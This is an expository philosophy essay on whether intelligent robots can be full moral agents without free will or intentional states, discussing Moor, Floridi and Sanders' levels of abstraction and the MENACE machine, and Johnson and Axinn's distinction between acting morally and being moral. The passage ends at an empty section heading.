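# Can intelligent robots be full moral agents without free will or intentional states?

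## What a full moral agent is, and what free will and intentional states are

A moral agent is something that can be the source of morally good or bad action. Adult humans are the usual example, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could also be a moral agent. Much of the disagreement is about what must go on inside the machine. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that a robot can count as a moral agent whether or not it has free will or mental states. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn hold that a robot could perform moral actions and still not be moral.

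Suppose a care robot handing out evening medicines on a hospital ward gives a woman the drug meant for the man in the next bed, and she becomes seriously ill. Did the robot do something wrong, or did it only malfunction? If a nurse had made the mistake, the ward manager would ask what she believed was in the vial, whether she meant any harm, and whether she could have checked the label. If an infusion pump had delivered the wrong dose, the manager would send it for repair and find out who had set it up. The dispute is about whether the robot should be treated like the nurse or like the pump, and which facts about the robot would decide this.

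The woman in the bed is a moral patient, meaning that she can be wronged or benefited in a way that matters morally. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because people can wrong a baby but a baby cannot wrong anyone. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, separate the question of whether something is a moral agent from whether it is a moral patient, though they note that some ethical theories make moral agency a condition of moral consideration. Whether anyone could wrong the robot depends on other features. Many writers take consciousness to be enough for moral status, but according to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), it is arguably not required, because having desires that can be satisfied might also be enough.

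### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four meanings of "ethical agent". They differ greatly in strength, and his scheme is still a convenient way to say how much someone is claiming for a robot.

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A computerised watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for slave boys as riders. The care robot easily meets this definition because it made someone ill.

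An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground and a cash machine that checks the account and pays out the right amount. A care robot that keeps its drug drawer locked until the patient's wristband matches the prescription would also be an implicit ethical agent. Its designers weighed the ethical considerations beforehand, so the robot does not weigh them itself.

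Explicit ethical agents can identify the ethically relevant information in various situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor's model is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. Moor also imagined a disaster-relief robot that decides whom to help first. On a hospital ward, an explicit ethical agent might weigh a confused patient's refusal of a drug against the harm of a missed dose. Moor called these agents futuristic in 2007, and Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, has written that engineers are only beginning to develop them.

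Finally, there are full ethical agents. They too make ethical judgments across a wide range of cases and can often justify them, but they also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, the features that people normally attribute to themselves as ethical beings. Normal adult humans are the prime example. Here, "full moral agent" likewise means a moral agent in the way that a normal adult is one, which includes being open to praise and blame.

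Moor left it open whether a robot could become a full agent. He thought it unlikely in the foreseeable future, "if at all", and in the magazine version of his argument, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he advised roboticists to aim at explicit agents meanwhile. Winfield also sees a huge gap between full agents and those below them, but he attributes it to the need for something close to human-level intelligence. This differs from the obstacle in Moor's definition, because a robot could become as clever as a nurse without that settling whether it is conscious or free.

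Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. This objection is somewhat plausible for the watch. How far up Moor's scale it applies depends on what counts as an action, and philosophers usually define action partly in terms of intentional states.

### Intentional states

Actions differ from other things people do, such as breathing. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, illustrates the difference with a man called John. His fear that he was dehydrating and his belief that milk would quench his thirst explain why he drank the milk, while the sand in his eye explains why he blinked. On this account, an agent is a being whose intentional states, such as beliefs and fears, cause its behaviour, and a moral agent is one whose intentional states and actions are guided by moral considerations.

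An intentional state is a mental state that is about something, such as a belief, desire, fear or intention. This aboutness is called intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow aimed at a target, an image drawn from the word's Latin root. An intentional state can be about something that does not exist, as when a nurse fears an allergy that her patient does not have.

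An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. Intending to do something is only one kind, and believing something is another. If a nurse injects morphine believing that the vial holds saline, she has an intentional state, because her belief is about the vial, but she does not give morphine on purpose. The claim that moral agency requires intentionality therefore means that a moral agent must have mental states that are about things. It does not mean that every wrong must be deliberate, which would excuse careless nurses as well as careless robots.

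Words and pictures are about things too, but nobody thinks a drug label has a mind. Philosophers therefore use the term original intentionality for the kind that does not depend on someone else's. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* says that if computers proved capable of original intentionality, people would naturally describe them as having minds, although some philosophers hope to find its basis in causal patterns that are not mental. The care robot's record is about the woman in the bed. The parties disagree about whether that record amounts to a belief of the robot's own or is about her only because programmers and nurses use it that way.

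### Free will

Free will is a kind of control over one's choices and actions. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starting definition meant to be neutral between theories, that free will is whatever control persons need over their conduct to be morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Free Will* (2002) reports that early modern philosophers widely saw two aspects in it, the freedom to do otherwise and the power of self-determination, which is roughly being the source of what one does.

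Determinism seems to threaten both. It is the thesis that the distant past and the laws of nature together allow only one course of events. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (in a non-political sense), think that people do have free will and that their free choices are not determined.

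The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) reduces the incompatibilist case to two short arguments. One starts from alternatives:

1. If someone acts of her own free will, she could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, no one can do otherwise than she actually does.
3. So if determinism is true, no one acts of her own free will.

The other argument has the same structure but concerns the source of an action. A person acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of her action, and in a deterministic world the conditions that guarantee her action were in place before she was born.

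Compatibilists reject one or the other premise of the argument from alternatives. Classical compatibilists, in the tradition of Hobbes and Hume, denied the second. They held that "the nurse could have checked the label" means that she would have checked it if she had wanted to, which can be true in a deterministic world. In a well-known counterexample, Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her unable even to want to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, brings her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have picked it up, because she was unable to want to. Other compatibilists deny the first premise. Daniel Dennett gives the example of Martin Luther, who allegedly said that he could do no other and whose stand still looks free. List (2025) retells and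 disputes this case in *Can AI systems have free will?*

List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. Most philosophers, it seems, would not conclude that a care robot lacks free will just because it runs a deterministic program. To conclude that the robot has free will, a compatibilist would still have to find something in it that counts as wanting or choosing.

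### Consciousness, and why it is a separate matter

A thing is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that thing. Moor listed phenomenal consciousness with intentionality and free will, and people easily confuse the three.

List distinguishes consciousness from free will using two imaginary beings. A "philosophical zombie" chooses and controls its actions without experiencing anything, while a passive "experience machine" has experiences but controls nothing. Intentional states also seem separable from experience. An itch is an experience but arguably isn't about anything, while a nurse in dreamless sleep still believes that her patient is allergic to penicillin.

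On some views, intentional states can't be separated from consciousness, because nothing can really desire unless it can feel. Requiring intentional states would then mean requiring consciousness too. *Artificial Persons* (July 2026) describes this as one controversial view among others, and *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) leaves open whether full moral agency needs consciousness at all. Showing that a robot lacks experiences therefore does not by itself show that it lacks beliefs or free will.

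### Standard and functionalist accounts

Behdadi and Munthe find that most of the debate is between two conceptions of moral agency. On the standard account, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and be phenomenally conscious. On the functionalist account, it is enough to have suitable behaviour and reactions, which defenders of the standard account regard as mere signs of those inner capacities.

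Their main representative of the standard account is Deborah Johnson (not the Johnson who writes with Axinn). She holds that an agent must have an internal state, consisting of its own beliefs, desires and other intentional states, that gives it a reason to act and causes its bodily movements. For the functionalist account they use Floridi and Sanders, who ask whether the thing interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt how it does so. Floridi and Sanders ask these questions at a chosen "level of abstraction", meaning a selected set of observable features. After the accident on the ward, Johnson would ask whether the robot believed anything about the vial, while Floridi and Sanders would look at how the robot operates and what it brought about.

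"Functionalist" is an awkward label, as Behdadi and Munthe warn, because it also refers to a theory of the mind, which says that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role. Someone could hold that theory and think that moral agents need beliefs and desires, and that robots can have them. In this debate, that person would not be a functionalist about moral agency.

Behdadi and Munthe doubt that the two camps are discussing the same concept. They recommend dropping the question and asking instead how far people should include machines in practices such as holding someone responsible. Their diagnosis is persuasive, but it does not follow that the question should be dropped, because the two camps could also resolve the confusion by saying which concept they mean.

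### The question, stated exactly

A condition is necessary for moral agency if nothing could be a moral agent without it. We can ask whether free will is necessary for being the source of morally good or bad action, and whether it is necessary for being a full moral agent. The same two questions apply to intentional states, and the answers can differ. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, whom Behdadi and Munthe quote, think that a being needs intentionality and free will to be held morally responsible, but that a machine needs neither to do the right thing and justify it by an ethical principle. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds a similar split in the use of the term "artificial moral agent". Some authors use it for a bearer of rights and responsibilities, while others use it in a thinner sense from software engineering.

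Two of the answers may be true by definition. If free will is defined as the control that moral responsibility requires, then a full moral agent needs it, and the dispute is over what that control consists of. If an action is behaviour caused by intentional states, as Brey holds, then nothing without intentional states can be the source of any action, good or bad. Floridi and Sanders must be using "action" more broadly, and they need to justify doing so. Gogoshin (2021) challenges the link between responsibility and an inner life, arguing in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that in practice people praise and blame based on conduct, not inner reasons, so a robot that reliably kept moral rules could be responsible enough to belong to the moral community.

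Whether robots have free will or intentional states is a separate question from whether they need them to be moral agents. The second question is about what moral agency requires, and its answer would be the same even if nobody had ever built a robot. Floridi and Sanders claim that robots do not need them, so proof that the care robot has beliefs, or that it has none, would neither support nor refute their thesis.

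Philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires and whether machines can have it. Deborah Johnson holds that moral agents need intentional states of their own and that computers have none. Moor grants for the sake of argument that robots lack free will, but questions whether acting ethically requires it, since a chess program can play championship chess without it. His argument covers only what he calls explicit agents, because his definition of a full agent includes free will. List thinks that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and that an AI system could have it. He might one day agree with Floridi and Sanders that a care robot was a moral agent when it gave the wrong drug, but his judgment would depend partly on the robot having free will, which they do not require.

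## Floridi and Sanders: a moral agent is identified by what it does

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders tried to separate what makes something a moral agent from what makes it responsible, two questions that people usually treat as one. Floridi restated their theory in *The Ethics of Information* (2013) and called it "mindless morality". Floridi and Sanders begin with a method for describing systems, use it to define an agent, and then specify which agents are moral agents.

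### Levels of abstraction

In an example of Floridi's, you overhear three people at a party discussing something you can't identify. Alice, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Bob, who tinkers in his spare time, says the engine isn't the original one and the leather is worn. Carol, an economist, says spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, but a motorcycle or an aeroplane would also fit. Each person describes the same thing through a different set of observables.

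An observable is a variable that takes a fixed kind of value, together with a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. For example, "number of previous owners" is an observable whose values are whole numbers. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. If Dave wants to buy the car and checks everything that Alice and Bob check, his level includes both of theirs. Floridi calls Dave's level lower, or more concrete, which only means that it is more detailed.

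The choice of level also affects what seems to cause a change in the system. The system's state is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and a transition is a change from one state to another. If we observe the car's speed but not its accelerator pedal, the car seems to speed up to 60 miles per hour by itself. If we also observe the pedal, the car seems to be responding to the driver. Much of the trouble with the theory comes from this dependence on the chosen level.

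Floridi thinks people disagree about what an agent is because they haven't specified the level of abstraction at which they are asking. He takes Alan Turing as his model. In 1950, Turing asked what a machine would have to do to pass as intelligent to a judge who could observe only a typed conversation, and he avoided defining intelligence itself.

### Three criteria for being an agent

Floridi starts from a very broad definition, on which an agent is any system that is part of an environment and produces an effect on it over time. Alice fits this definition, but so does an earthquake, and he thinks that earthquakes can hardly count as agents. He therefore adds three criteria:

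- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other, as when a program takes in one value and puts out another.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

"Autonomy" is a much weaker word here than in most moral philosophy, since even a pendulum has it. To show what each criterion contributes, Floridi imagines watching various things through a video camera for 30 seconds:

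| What the camera shows | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | no | no |
| Pendulum | no | yes | no |
| Solar system | no | yes | yes |
| Postbox or mill | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no | yes |
| Juggernaut (a huge vehicle that crushes whatever is in its way) | yes | yes | no |
| Alice | yes | yes | yes |

Only Alice is an agent. The rock interacts with its surroundings by reflecting light and slowly eroding, but neither process appears as an interaction in a short video. The pendulum keeps swinging while nothing visible acts on it. Floridi leaves one combination empty because he finds it hard to conceive of something that adapts without being interactive or autonomous.

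The entry for an ordinary thermostat is hard to defend. The thermostat seems to follow the same rule on Friday as on Monday, so it is unclear why it counts as adaptable. Floridi later describes a hospital thermostat that also monitors how the patients are doing, and he says it is neither autonomous nor adaptable. His use of a different level of abstraction there may explain the change, but he doesn't say how half a minute of video could show a thermostat changing its rule.

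The care robot from the hospital ward is interactive because it scans a wristband and hands over a pill. It is autonomous if it starts its evening round by its own clock. It is adaptable if it learns, for example by gradually working out which patients need more time to swallow, and it then meets all three criteria. If observers can see that it repeats one fixed routine every evening, it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent, even if it poisons patients.

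### MENACE, the matchbox machine

Floridi uses MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, to explain the difference between changing state and changing the rules for changing state. The computer scientist Donald Michie described MENACE in 1961. It is made of matchboxes and coloured beads, and it learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe).

MENACE plays noughts and moves first. It has one matchbox for each of the 304 positions it can face, counting symmetrical positions as the same. Each colour of bead in a box stands for a different legal move in that position. On MENACE's turn, someone finds the box for the current board, draws a bead at random and makes the move for that colour.

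After the game, the same person adjusts each box that MENACE used, at most five in all. If MENACE lost, the person removes one bead of the colour drawn from that box. If the game was a draw, the person replaces that bead with two of the same colour, and if MENACE won, with four.

Suppose a box holds beads for three moves, four beads each, and MENACE draws a red one. The chance of red was 4/12, or 33%. For the next time this position comes up, it depends on the result:

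- After a loss, 3 of the 11 remaining beads are red, so the chance is 27%.
- After a draw, it is 5/13, or 38%.
- After a win, it is 7/15, or 47%.

If choosing red leads to four losses before any win or draw, the box has no red beads left, and MENACE can never make that move from that position again. After enough games, MENACE stops losing.

Is MENACE an agent? Floridi's answer depends on what we observe.

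If we watch a single game, we see crosses going in and noughts coming out, so MENACE is interactive. The position on the board doesn't determine which move it will make, so it also appears autonomous. But we can't tell from one game whether the way it chooses moves changes. At this level MENACE is not adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

If we watch a whole tournament, we see MENACE lose early games and then stop losing. Standard statistical methods would show that its choices in the same positions had changed. We can't see any beads, so the best rule we can state for its play is something like "in this position it makes the red move a third of the time", and that rule later stops being true. MENACE is adaptable at this level and therefore an agent.

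Finally, we can open the boxes and read the instructions. The rule is to find the box, draw a bead, and adjust the beads after the game. This rule stays the same in every game. Only the number of beads changes, and the beads are now part of the state we observe. What looked like a change of rule was therefore a change of state, so MENACE is not adaptable, and Floridi concludes that it isn't an agent at this level.

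He thinks the same is true of machine learning in general, including dictation software that adapts to its owner's voice. People who buy such software usually can't read its code. He says the appropriate level for them is one that leaves out the code, and at that level the software is an agent.

### From agents to moral agents

Floridi calls an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil. A moral agent is an agent capable of such an action. In his book he connects this test to a metaphysical theory in which everything that exists has at least minimal value and evil consists in destroying or impoverishing things. The test doesn't depend on that theory, since killing a patient is an evil on almost any view. The test is also neutral on whether an action is good or evil because of its outcome or the intention behind it.

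Floridi applies the test to two entities, H and W, which we watch through a security camera in a hospital. Both respond to a patient in a bed by recording facts about the patient's health. Both make decisions of their own, for example about the temperature of the room, and both revise their procedures after seeing which treatments worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. One of them is a human being and the other is an artificial agent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

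1. H and W are both interactive, autonomous and adaptable, so both are agents.
2. H did something evil, and W did something good.
3. An agent that can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent.
4. So H and W are both moral agents, although one of them is artificial.

Floridi asks whether we could tell which is which, and says that if we can't, we should agree that some machines are moral agents. The conclusion follows from the definitions whether or not we can tell. He asks the question so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say what the camera is missing.

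Floridi and Sanders consider four possible requirements for moral agency: goals, intentional states, freedom and responsibility. They reply that nobody has guaranteed access to an agent's intentional states. On freedom, they reply that a learning machine could have acted differently, and on responsibility, that a thing can be the source of an evil without being to blame for it.

He replies briefly to the objection that artificial agents have no goals. They can behave in goal-directed ways and even get better at it, so we could add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables and both H and W would still pass. He leaves it off because he also wants to discuss organisations and other groups, and thinks a level without goals makes some of their moral effects easier to understand. This is a good reply if having a goal just means behaving in a goal-directed way. It will not satisfy someone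 who thinks having a goal means wanting something, but that person is really objecting that machines lack intentional states.

### The threshold function

Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function to determine which moral agents are good. The function takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns a single value. People agree beforehand on a limit, which Floridi calls the tolerance. An agent is morally good if its value never goes over that limit.

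Suppose an e-mail filter learns what its user wants to read. Its threshold function is the percentage of the last 1,000 messages that it got wrong, either by blocking a genuine message or by letting junk through. The user sets the tolerance at 2%. If the filter blocks 11 genuine messages and lets through 6 junk ones, its error rate is 1.7%, so it is still morally good. If it makes 24 mistakes in the next 1,000 messages, the rate is 2.4% and it is no longer morally good.

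The result depends heavily on how people set up the function. One of the 11 blocked messages might have been a letter from the hospital, but the function counts it the same as an advertisement that got through. If the user counts every blocked genuine message as ten mistakes, the first 1,000 messages score 116 instead of 17, or 11.6%, which puts the filter well over the limit even though its behavior hasn't changed. Floridi acknowledges that people have to use ethical judgment to choose the tolerance. For human agents, he doubts that we could express all the relevant observables mathematically, and he expects some kind of consensus to set most of their thresholds.

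It is also unclear why a filter that stays under 2% is morally good and not merely reliable. Floridi's reason is that people value their e-mail. In a stranger example of his, a computer game uses something like MENACE as the player's opponent. If the program still loses after a reasonable learning period, he says, it behaves unethically, because it gives the player a false idea of his own skill and might hurt the game's sales. "Unethical" here seems to mean little more than "not working as it should".

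Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, make a broader version of this complaint, arguing that Floridi extends moral agency to more things only by removing most of its content. A system that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients can make decisions with serious moral consequences, but it does not understand justice or harm. They would say that such a system has a moral role without being a moral agent. Floridi could answer that his definition does not require understanding, but then it is fair to ask why he calls these systems moral agents rather than "sources of good and harm".

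### What happens when someone reads the code

Suppose the nurses have watched the care robot get better at its rounds for months. At their level of abstraction it is an agent, and since it can poison people, it is a moral agent. After the accident, the hospital asks an investigator whether the robot did something wrong. She reads the code and finds a fixed procedure that updates a table of numbers. At her level, the robot never changed its rules and so was never an agent. She now has to report that the robot could not have done wrong, a conclusion she reached only because she examined it thoroughly.

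The same reasoning seems to apply to people:

1. MENACE is not adaptable when we can see the beads, because its learning is then a change of state under a fixed rule.
2. If a complete description of Alice's neurons is possible, her learning is also a change of state under fixed rules, namely the laws of nature.
3. So at the level of her neurons, Alice is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

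One could reject the second premise. Floridi mentions both the followers of Hobbes, who expect science to one day model a human being as an automaton, and their critics, who think no such model is possible. But if it were possible, few people would conclude that Alice had never been an agent.

Floridi uses a similar argument to defend artificial agents. He says that even if we found a level at which we could trace everything a machine did to its designer, it isn't clear that the machine would stop being a moral agent. Otherwise, we might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that there are no moral agents at all. This is a good answer to people who dismiss a robot because it is "only following its program". But it also means that losing agency at one level doesn't settle whether Alice or MENACE is an agent, so Floridi needs to say which level counts.

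Floridi would count too many things as agents if meeting the three criteria at just one level were enough. One of his examples is SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. He counts the paint as an agent if we observe both the vibrations and the electrical properties, but not if we also include a model of how the paint works. A warning about cracks in a bridge could save lives, so the paint can cause moral good. By his definitions, it would be a moral agent at the level where it is an agent. Floridi doesn't draw this conclusion, and he insists that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level.

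Floridi could also avoid the problem by changing his account of adaptability. When he introduces the criterion, he remarks that if a system stores its rules as a visible part of its state, adaptability may follow from interactivity and autonomy. The beads in MENACE seem to be rules of this kind. On that reading, opening the boxes shows us how MENACE adapts, and it remains an agent. Alice would also remain an agent if we could see all her neurons. Floridi would have to give up the contrast between watching the tournament and reading the instructions, but systems would no longer stop being agents when we inspect them.

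### The designer's view

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept the method of levels but use it against Floridi and Sanders. They distinguish the user's view of an artificial agent from the designer's, and imagine that a table controls what the agent does. In some agents the table is fixed, while others can rewrite part or all of it. An agent with a fixed table might look like a human agent to its users, but its designer can see the difference. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They think the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even when the agent can rewrite the whole table and meets every condition that Floridi and Sanders set.

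The point about unmodifiable tables is persuasive. A machine could be programmed to play noughts and crosses badly for 200 games and perfectly after that. It would learn nothing from its games and would improve at the same point whoever it played. Someone watching a tournament could take it for a learner like MENACE, and would then call both machines agents. Someone who read the instructions for both and used Floridi's definition would say that neither is adaptable, and so neither is an agent. But only MENACE changes how it plays because of its games. Adaptability was supposed to capture this difference, and the theory as Floridi applies it misses it at both levels.

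The conclusion about responsibility is less of a threat because Floridi also says that calling a machine a moral agent doesn't relieve its creator of responsibility.

### Choosing a level for a purpose

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri report a more general objection by Deborah Johnson and Miller, who argued in 2008 that Floridi makes moral agency relative to a description. Johnson and Miller hold that morality already has its own level of abstraction and its own concepts, so anyone who picks a different level without an independent reason, and then finds moral agents there, is assuming what needs to be proved.

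Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that Floridi treats "this is a moral agent at a certain level" as if it meant "this really is a moral agent". Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker may be useful, but it doesn't give the car a mind. They regard levels of abstraction as tools that organise what we know about things but can't determine what those things are. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter in a collection on Floridi's philosophy of technology, similarly interprets the theory as the view that moral agents are essentially systems seen through a particular level of abstraction.

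Floridi had already answered objections of this kind in his book, where he denies that his approach makes every description equally good. Alice is tall compared with Bob but not with a basketball player, yet her height stays the same, and people can't say whatever they like about it. Likewise, describing water by its chemical composition doesn't make it a matter of opinion that water is H2O. People choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, and some levels serve that purpose better than others. A small boy can treat his father's shoes as ships, but if he grows up to be Columbus, he will need a different level to sail to America. Critics who think that machines are not moral agents should therefore propose a better level. Floridi says that appealing to freedom and intentionality doesn't help explain agency, because they are even more obscure.

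This deals with the charge that the theory is merely subjective. Whether MENACE plays differently by the end of the tournament and what its instructions say are both matters of fact. The theory also fits many practical decisions. A ward manager can decide whether the robot can keep handing out medicines by looking at its record of mistakes, without the code an engineer would need to repair it.

But purposes can't settle the dispute about moral agency, because the two sides have different ones. Floridi wants to assess harm that no individual human caused, for example when many teams have worked on a piece of software over many years. His opponents want to know whom it makes sense to blame or ask for reasons. They can say that their purpose requires a level of abstraction that includes intentional states, and nothing in the method of abstraction shows that they are wrong.

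Floridi also requires that human beings count as moral agents at the right level, but this doesn't rule out many levels. Alice already counted as an agent on his initial broad definition, which he dropped only because it also included earthquakes. He argued that the level can't be right because it makes agents of things that obviously aren't agents. Critics make the same argument about his own level and artificial agents, and he replies that they must first show that the result is unacceptable. He never showed this for earthquakes. In the preface to the same book he complains that people rely too much on intuition in ethics, so he can hardly say that his intuition about earthquakes is better than theirs about e-mail filters.

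### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has since applied similar ideas to generative AI. In a 2023 article on ChatGPT and other language models, quoted in Striano's *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, he describes AI as agency without intelligence. The article calls these systems revolutionary because they have "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". They can act without being able to understand or reflect on anything.

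This mostly continues the earlier theory. Floridi had already written in 2013 that artificial agents were not cognitively intelligent but could still be sources of moral action. But the emphasis has moved from whether a machine can change its own rules to whether it can get things done. The claim that Striano quotes is about action in general, so it doesn't by itself make a chatbot a moral agent. On Floridi's account, the chatbot would also have to be able to cause good or evil, a test that one giving medical advice would easily pass.

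It is harder to say whether a chatbot is adaptable, for the same reason it was hard with MENACE. Suppose a user corrects a chatbot and it answers differently for the rest of the conversation, while the numbers that make up the underlying model stay the same. The user would say the chatbot has changed how it responds, but an engineer who treats the whole conversation as input would say it has followed one fixed rule throughout.

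Striano thinks that purposeful behaviour is enough for agency, given the right theory of action, but he finds the separation of agency from intelligence less surprising than Floridi does. He points out that plants also act purposefully and successfully, and people have rarely called them intelligent.

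## Johnson and Axinn: a robot can act morally but cannot be moral

Floridi's security camera shows one agent killing a patient and another curing her, and that is enough for Floridi to count both as moral agents. Aaron Johnson, a roboticist, and Sidney Axinn, a philosopher, think that how an agent arrives at its actions matters most. In *Acting vs. being moral* (2014), they accept that an autonomous robot might do things that people could call moral if a human did them, but they deny that the robot itself could be moral.

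One index lists the first author as Amy M. Johnson, probably a mistake for Aaron M. Johnson. It places this author in electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, and *Aaron Johnson*, a profile from the university's GRASP robotics lab, says he received his doctorate in that field in 2014. CMU Robotics Institute's *Roboethics* lists an Aaron M. Johnson among its researchers on the ethics of robots.

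Johnson and Axinn describe two ways in which a robot could come to do the right thing. It could mimic what its makers do, or it could follow the instructions they gave it. Suppose the care robot always raises a patient's bed before handing her a tablet, either because it has recorded nurses doing so or because a programmer told it to. The nurses and the programmer did this to stop patients choking, and the robot reproduces the action without having had to think of the reason. The argument is roughly:

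1. Being moral depends more on the process by which someone answers a moral question than on the answer.
2. A robot arrives at its answers by copying people or following their instructions.
3. Neither of these is the process that being moral requires.
4. So a robot can give the right answers without being moral.

The third premise needs more support. A student nurse also begins by copying other nurses and following protocols, and nobody concludes that she isn't moral. But people expect her to learn why the protocols exist, and to refuse to follow one that would hurt somebody. Johnson and Axinn therefore need to say what the student has, or will acquire, that the robot could never have.

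According to Nautilus' *Robots Show Us Who We Are*, Winfield and his colleagues call one of their own robots an "ethical zombie", although its reasoning is completely transparent and they can replay it if something goes wrong. Johnson and Axinn would say that the robot's process is the wrong kind, even when people can see all of it. Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, has reached a similar conclusion about more recent systems, according to the university's *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*.

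### Moral style

Johnson and Axinn argue that the process matters more than the answer. As evidence, they point out that ethicists disagree about the right answer to many moral questions, depending on their "moral style". The term seems to mean a person's general way of approaching such questions.

Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care. One doctor gives it to the younger patient because she has more years to live. Another refuses to rank people by age and gives it to the older patient, who arrived first. At most one of them can be right, but both may be conscientious people who have thought hard about what they owe their patients. If the hospital tossed a coin instead, the result would match one doctor's choice, but nobody would call the coin moral. So a moral person can give the wrong answer, and giving the same answer as a moral person is not enough to be moral.

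The example supports the first premise, but disagreement alone does not. People also disagree about hard medical questions, where getting the answer right matters more than how the doctor reached it. Someone who thinks ethics is similar could say that one of the doctors made a moral mistake, and that a machine that never made such mistakes would have what we most want from a moral agent.

Moral styles also make it harder to exclude machines. If the first doctor is moral, then adding up expected years of life is an acceptable process, and a computer can do that sum. Johnson and Axinn could reply that the doctor does more than the sum, because she accepts it as the right way to decide and holds herself to the result. But then her relation to her style makes her moral, whichever style it is. Kant gives the most developed account of that relation.

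### Decisions that nobody may delegate

Johnson and Axinn had first drawn their distinction in a paper about weapons, *The Morality of Autonomous Robots*, which the *Journal of Military Ethics* published in 2013. They asked whether people should ever leave the decision to take a human life to a machine, and they answered that nobody should. They gave four reasons for a ban on autonomous robots in lethal operations:

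- The robot treats a human being as an object and not as a person with dignity.
- A machine can only mimic moral actions and cannot be moral.
- A machine running a program has no feelings about the seriousness of killing someone.
- Using such a robot violates military honour.

In 2014 they extended the second reason beyond war. They distinguish what is illegal for an agent to do, which depends on the current political leadership's laws, from decisions so innately moral that we can't delegate them to a machine, "no matter how advanced it appears". A government could make it legal for the care robot to decide whether to overrule a dying patient who refuses treatment. If that decision is innately moral, the hospital would still be wrong to let the robot make it. Handing out tablets on a doctor-approved schedule is presumably not such a decision.

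Most of the criticism concerns the reason based on dignity. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, discusses it in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. She quotes Johnson and Axinn's claim that people who program a robot for killing treat their victims, who are rational beings, like mere objects. Pop replies that if human dignity comes from our ability to make our own choices, then missiles and air strikes violate it as much as robots do. She also considers defining dignity as a high rank, so that a being of lower rank insults us by killing us, but finds it counter-intuitive that a virus would then violate its victim's dignity. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* contains the related complaint that supporters of a ban have not agreed on any property that all autonomous weapons and no other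 weapons have, and that is always incompatible with dignity.

These are good objections to the first reason, but they don't affect the second. If Johnson and Axinn are right that some decisions call for a moral process, the commander does wrong by handing such a decision to a robot, whether or not the victim suffers a special indignity.

The second reason has its own problem, because someone can accept that machines are not moral and still reject the ban. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, makes this kind of argument. One of its examples is Harpy, a munition that circles over a limited area searching for enemy radars. On this view, such machines inherit their goals from us, and they can't commit war crimes but "can only malfunction or make mistakes". Morality belongs instead to the whole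 system, including the people in it. MacIntosh (2017) similarly sees little that is philosophically new in delegating a task to a robot, apart from the limits of the technology, because law and morality already cover deputies whom we don't directly control.

Johnson and Axinn could answer MacIntosh that a soldier is a deputy who can be moral. He can see that the people at the radar station are surrendering and hold his fire. To answer the defence of Harpy, they would have to say that the officer who launches it has not made the moral decision, since he decides to attack radars in an area and never considers the particular people beside one of them. But much the same is true of an officer who shells a target beyond the horizon. The ban therefore also requires the premise that somebody must make a moral decision about each killing, which does not follow from the claim that a machine cannot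 be moral.

### The categorical imperative

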